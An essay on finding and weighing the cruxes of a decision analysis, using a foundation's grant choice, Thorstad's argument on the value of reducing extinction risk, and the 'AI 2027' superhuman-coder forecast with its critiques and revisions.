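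Muehlhauser doubts that people can easily build on one another's short papers. He learns more from work that takes one to five years of full-time effort. He could not tell that Saif Khan's papers on the computer chip industry were making strategic progress until around the eighth, about two years in. A critic replied that Khan's series shows the value of publishing in pieces, since others could criticise each paper before Khan drew them together. Muehlhauser accepted that small pieces can add up, but said this almost never works unless the same author or team carries the background knowledge from one to the next. The foundation could act on both suggestions by asking one person to work on the whole question and publish each part when it is finished.

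### Settling a few cruxes first

Jordan Arel's *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically* offers a more ambitious solution. It argues that if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and reaches "deep reflection" on all the remaining cruxes, humanity should get everything else right. Researchers could therefore concentrate on these two primary cruxes, in Arel's looser sense of the word, and leave the secondary ones for later.

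Arel considers two objections. Deep reflection may be unrealistic, in which case solving many secondary cruxes one by one could be more efficient. It might also be wrong to aim for the best possible future now, rather than concentrating on survival and improving the future afterwards. Arel gives three replies:

- There may be too many secondary cruxes to get them all right without some overall process.
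- Humanity may not reach deep reflection by default before it makes commitments that are hard to reverse, such as settling space or deciding who governs superintelligence.
- Changing course may become harder the longer people wait, especially as AI speeds events up.

The last two points answer the second objection fairly well, if such commitments do come early. The first is a weaker answer to the worry about realism, because needing an overall process doesn't make one achievable. Solving only some of the secondary cruxes might still do more good than trying and failing to reach deep reflection.

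A reader objected that people already struggle to identify cruxes and that sorting them into primary and secondary doesn't help, and asked for an example. Part of the difficulty is that the two primary cruxes are very broad. "Prevent existential catastrophe" includes disputes about whether to pause AI training, which laws to pass and when donors should spend. Arel acknowledges that the picture is less clear at this level, because several different sets of smaller cruxes might each be enough. The proposal can still help researchers decide which questions to postpone, but even if the foundation fully accepted Arel's view, it would need to do nearly all of its original analysis.

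### When to stop adding cruxes

Listing a crux takes one sentence, but analyzing it means estimating it and checking how it combines with everything else, so an analysis should usually cover far fewer cruxes than the list. Authors should list every factor they know of that could realistically reverse the advice. They should investigate another factor, or search for new ones, only while the expected improvement in the decision justifies the effort, expense and delay.

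Suppose that missing a real crux would cost the foundation the equivalent of $1 million on average, and that consulting one more critic costs $5,000. If the critic has a 2% chance of finding such a crux, the conversation is worth $20,000, so the foundation should have it. If several more critics find nothing and the chance falls to 0.3%, the next conversation is worth only $3,000, so the foundation can stop. In practice these figures would be guesses, but the results of recent searches can help estimate the chance of finding more.

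Karnofsky makes a similar point about searching for new crucial considerations. He believed that effective altruists or their predecessors had found all the major ones very early, and that no revolutionary one had appeared for more than a decade when he wrote. He took this as a sign that the easiest ones to find had already been found, and recommended working on known questions instead. His argument applies to ideas that many people have spent years looking for. The foundation's staff have spent perhaps a few days on their question, so they have less reason to stop looking.

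Puy and colleagues recommend that modellers check how much more uncertain the result has become each time they add a factor. If a new factor greatly widens the range of results and nobody has evidence about its value, including it may do little to help the foundation decide what to do. The staff could leave it out of the main calculation but report its threshold.

Authors also need to be careful how they describe the factors they leave out. Levins points out that "plants need nutrients" is a realistic statement, but a model that names only zinc and magnesium wrongly suggests that nitrogen doesn't matter. Likewise, if a report names two side effects of a grant, readers may assume there are no others, so its author should say whether anyone looked for more.

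Levins described the search for robust results as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". The foundation might run out of time while every second critic is still naming a factor that reverses its advice. It would then know too little to advise on the full $10 million, and should make a smaller claim. It could recommend spending $2 million now on the grants that still look good after all the criticism, and say that it doesn't yet know what to do with the other $8 million.

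## Two published analyses examined for their cruxes

The foundation's analysis has one short formula, so its cruxes are fairly easy to find. Cruxes can be much harder to find in published work. Two well-known examples are an argument about the value of reducing extinction risk and a forecast of when AI will take over programming. Critics found that each result depended heavily on an assumption that many readers had probably overlooked.

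### The value of reducing extinction risk

Many people who work on existential risk think that the risk is high, perhaps 20% this century, and that reducing it even slightly is enormously valuable. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, a short account written for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes the view that reducing this risk would be by far the best use of our resources, ahead of tackling poverty or global health. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, even though a likely danger is usually more urgent than an unlikely one.

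He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, this is worth four centuries. Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything expected after it, so the project is worth

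fr × v/r = fv

A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. When the risk is higher, the project removes more danger, but humanity will probably die of something else soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. At 20%, the project lowers this century's risk to 18% and raises the value of the future from 4.0 centuries to 4.1.

A tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

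Thorstad also considers four ways to modify the simple model. The table shows how much several such changes matter. In every row except the second, the project removes a tenth of the risk.

| Change to the model | Value if risk is 20% now | Value if risk is 1% now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| The project removes one percentage point of risk | 0.05 | 1 |
| The second century is worth twice the first, the third three times, and so on | 0.5 | 10 |
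| The project lowers the risk in every century | 0.56 | 11 |
| After this century, risk falls to 0.01% per century | 200 | 10 |

A higher risk today makes the project more valuable only in the last row. That row assumes the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the later risk is q, the project is worth frv/q, or 0.1 × 0.2/0.0001 = 200 centuries. On the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the only viable way to combine a high estimate of today's risk with an astronomical value for reducing it.

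Whether the level of later risk could reverse a decision depends on the alternative. Suppose a funder can pay for either a safety project that removes 0.1% of this century's risk or a health programme worth 0.01 centuries (both figures are invented). If risk stays at 20% per century, the safety project is worth only 0.001 centuries, and the health programme is better. If later risk falls to 0.01% per century, the safety project is worth 2 centuries, 200 times as much as the health programme. The safety project is the better choice whenever later risk is below 2% per century.

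If the safety project could remove a tenth of this century's risk for the same money, it would be worth at least 0.1 centuries, and the funder should choose it even if risk never fell. So the time of perils hypothesis is a crux for the claim that reducing extinction risk outweighs nearly everything else, but not for every recommendation to work on reducing that risk.

### How soon risk has to fall

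Risk also has to fall quickly. If it stays at 20% for several centuries before dropping to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth much less.

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 centuries |
| 2 | 160 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 |

New dangers could also keep appearing. If one century in every ten had a 20% risk and the rest had 0.01%, the project would be worth about 1 century.

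One suggested reason why risk might fall is economic growth, which would let a richer society spend more on safety. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of the paper, discusses a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The commenter thinks the model's conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions, that safety research lowers risk exponentially and that it does so fast enough, though they hadn't checked this explicitly. If they are right, the model shows what would follow if safety research were that effective, but gives little independent reason to expect that it will be.

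Space settlement is another possibility. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of it but shares the worry that humanity won't last long without some "real game-changer". If each of six self-sufficient settlements had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all six would be below 0.01%. But the dangers may not be independent. A hostile superintelligence, for example, might be able to reach every settlement.

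Even a small chance that risk will fall greatly raises the value of reducing it today. If there is a 1% chance that risk drops to 0.01% next century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, removing a tenth of today's risk is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries. The funder should choose the safety project over the health programme once the probability of a time of perils is above about 0.5%. This is a strong reply to Thorstad for people who maximise expected value, but it will be less persuasive to anyone who, like Karnofsky's cluster thinkers, limits how much one uncertain input can count.

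The reply also shows why it's wrong to average the risk before calculating the project's value. If the two cases were equally likely, the average later risk would be about 10%, and at that risk the project would be worth only 0.2 centuries. Averaging the project's value in the two cases gives 100 centuries.

In a later paper, Thorstad objects to estimates that assume humanity will survive for a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply, illustrates his point with a risk of only 0.001% every thousand years, which gives humanity a 0.0045% chance of lasting that long. Such estimates are therefore far too high unless risk becomes almost zero. But the *expected* future at that risk is still about 100 million years, so the correction doesn't remove the case for reducing risk today.

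The role of later risk was already known, since Thorstad took his starting model from Ord, a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Thorstad notes that people often support the case with high estimates of existential risk, and a reader who hears only that today's risk is high and the future could be vast doesn't learn that later risk is the crux.

Varying today's risk wouldn't have exposed the problem. In a model that already assumes a later risk of 0.01%, varying today's risk from 10% to 30% makes the project worth 100 to 300 centuries, so the result looks robust. Varying the later risk would expose the problem immediately, but only if the model had a separate term for that risk.

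The assumption also matters to people who have already decided to work on extinction risk. If risk will stay high, a project that lowers it in every century is worth more than five times as much as one that lowers it by the same share in this century only. Funders who doubt the time of perils should therefore look for lasting improvements, such as institutions that will still prevent catastrophes in 200 years.

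### The forecast behind "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

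A separate forecast supported the dates. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their first method works as follows:

1. Start with AI's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes.
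2. Decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Estimate how fast the horizon will grow. They assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They thought it about as likely that the doubling time would stay constant, and gave a 10% chance that it would lengthen.
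4. Adjust for cost, speed and models that companies haven't released, and for AI tools speeding up AI research along the way.

The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on a set of research tasks. It then adds time to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

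Lifland's median was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. After considering factors outside both models, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who contributed to the project, gave 2033.

FutureSearch disagreed with Lifland mostly about the gaps, which it discusses as cruxes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Leaving aside the growth in time horizons, its median estimates for the gaps add up to about 62 months of progress at the 2024 rate, compared with about 25 for Lifland. They differed most over feedback, which Lifland estimated at 6 months and FutureSearch at 18. So readers could see from the start that experts who accepted the general approach still disagreed by several years.

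### A curve that reaches infinity

Two months later, a physicist who writes under the name titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the forecast's code. The main target was the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

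This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. By then the time horizon is infinite, so AI must have passed any threshold a forecaster could choose. The starting horizon hardly matters either. The table shows how long it would take to reach Lifland's threshold of 10 years of work, before the adjustments in step 4.

| | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
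| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 45 months |

A starting point 60 billion times lower delays the result by only eight months on the faster curve. The 10% figure matters much more, since lowering it to 5% would raise the limit from 45 months to 90. Yet the original forecast included no uncertainty about this figure.

METR, the organisation that measured the time horizons, had only 11 data points, too few to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted them almost equally well with two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers. One curve gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

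But the curve didn't determine the whole forecast. When a Reddit user ran the original simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting time horizon, the most likely year was still 2026, but the median moved to 2035. More than half of the simulations used other curves. titotal also concedes that the probability of the faster curve has little effect on the second method, in which time horizons don't have to grow as much.

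### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025 the forecasters published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They stood by faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise to infinity. They also expect very long tasks to depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which an AI can reuse once it has them.

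They had a good answer to the nanosecond test, which shortened the AI's horizon but left its doubling time unchanged. If doublings get faster as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. With both changes, the 36 or so extra doublings would add about 160 years, not eight months.

This doesn't justify the particular curve, though. The forecasters admit that their thinking on it was underdeveloped when they published. Lifland later estimated how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied, and his estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short time horizons.

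Another of titotal's tests led the forecasters to a bug. Run backwards to 2022, the model gave a research speed-up from AI of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down. For the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder, the code used a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median by about nine months.

The corrections, together with changes that another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, moved Lifland's median by the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

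The curve that titotal had criticised most accounted for less than half of this delay. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists the effects of an earlier round of changes, in May 2025, when allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months and changing when the faster curve could begin added five. The bigger problem was the estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

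None of these changes removed the curve, so it was still a crux. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing how quickly doublings get easier in the forecasters' next model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa built an alternative that doesn't use time horizons and has 8 adjustable inputs instead of 33. Its median forecast for AI automating 99% of AI research and development is mid-2032, which suggests that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't require the disputed curve. However, Kwa took about 15 hours to build and write up the model, based many of its inputs on educated guesses and other people's models, and assumed that algorithms were becoming about five times as efficient each year. The model could share some of the original forecast's mistakes.

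### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, describes the forecasters' next model, which put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because AI helped research less along the way in the new model. Changes to the model had moved the forecasters' views more than new evidence about AI had.

In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier again and reported that time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed. Lifland shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo shortened his from 5.5 to 4. Kokotajlo, impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

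| Forecast published | Milestone | Lifland's median | Other forecaster's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 (Jurkovic) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

The automated coder milestone is slightly easier to meet than the superhuman coder milestone. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

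In 2025 the second method gave Lifland a date of December 2028, but he set his median at 2030 because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found. By April 2026 he had replaced the model, yet his median was about the same as a year earlier, so his allowance for unknown problems held up better than the model's result.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was describing the old crux as a weakness. It acknowledged that people strongly disagree about the shape of the time-horizon curve, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". It therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

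A simple version of the second approach needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. In this version, the date depends substantially on the starting point. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which he regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the growth would take about 44 months.

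All three approaches gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is fairly weak evidence because the same few people chose the inputs for all three approaches, which also share much of the underlying model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before setting his inputs for the full version.

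They also compared the scenario with what had happened so far. Depending on the measure, AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario put the best Chinese models six months behind, close to the measured gap of about seven months. But China hadn't merged its main AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no rise in how important the public considered AI.

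The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so in December 2026 nobody can yet score its central prediction. The observed pace makes very late dates look less likely, but it doesn't show that the original model was sound, because a forecast can be nearly right even if its calculation contains a serious error.

### Whether the advice changed

The disputed curve was in the report from the start. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, in a version that appears to preserve the April 2025 wording, gives both the curve's probability and the 10% figure. But readers lacked a clear account of how much the result depended on these two numbers. The May update added an analysis of this. Nobody could have found the bug by reading the report, because the code didn't do what the forecasters intended.

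Fairly routine checks would have revealed both problems. The code was public, and *The practical value of flawed models* describes a quick look at it in which the writer set the probability of the faster curve to about zero but didn't notice how strange the curve was. Running the model backwards exposed the bug, and the forecasters say they hadn't tried this before publishing. To their credit, they had offered to pay for criticism, and they gave titotal and Johnson $500 each.

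The forecasters still recommend plans that would work if advanced AI came soon, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is enough to justify preparing for it. titotal recommends making plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. The forecasters agree, but think such plans have to take short timelines seriously.

The difference between 55% and 30% could matter for an individual decision. The reply mentions someone deciding whether to go to law school, who would regret the expense if AI transformed the economy before they graduated. A person willing to accept up to a 40% chance of that would have changed their decision when the forecast changed.

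The foundation might not have. Suppose that in spring 2025 it was choosing between spending its $10 million immediately and waiting until the end of 2027, and that it considered any money that arrived after a superhuman coder did to be too late. At 7% a year, its investments would grow by a factor of 1.2. Waiting would be worth 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54 per dollar on the original forecast and 1.2 × 0.70 = 0.84 on the corrected one, so it should spend now in both cases. If it expected its investments to grow by a factor of 1.5, the correction would raise the value of waiting from about 0.68 to 1.05, so it should wait.
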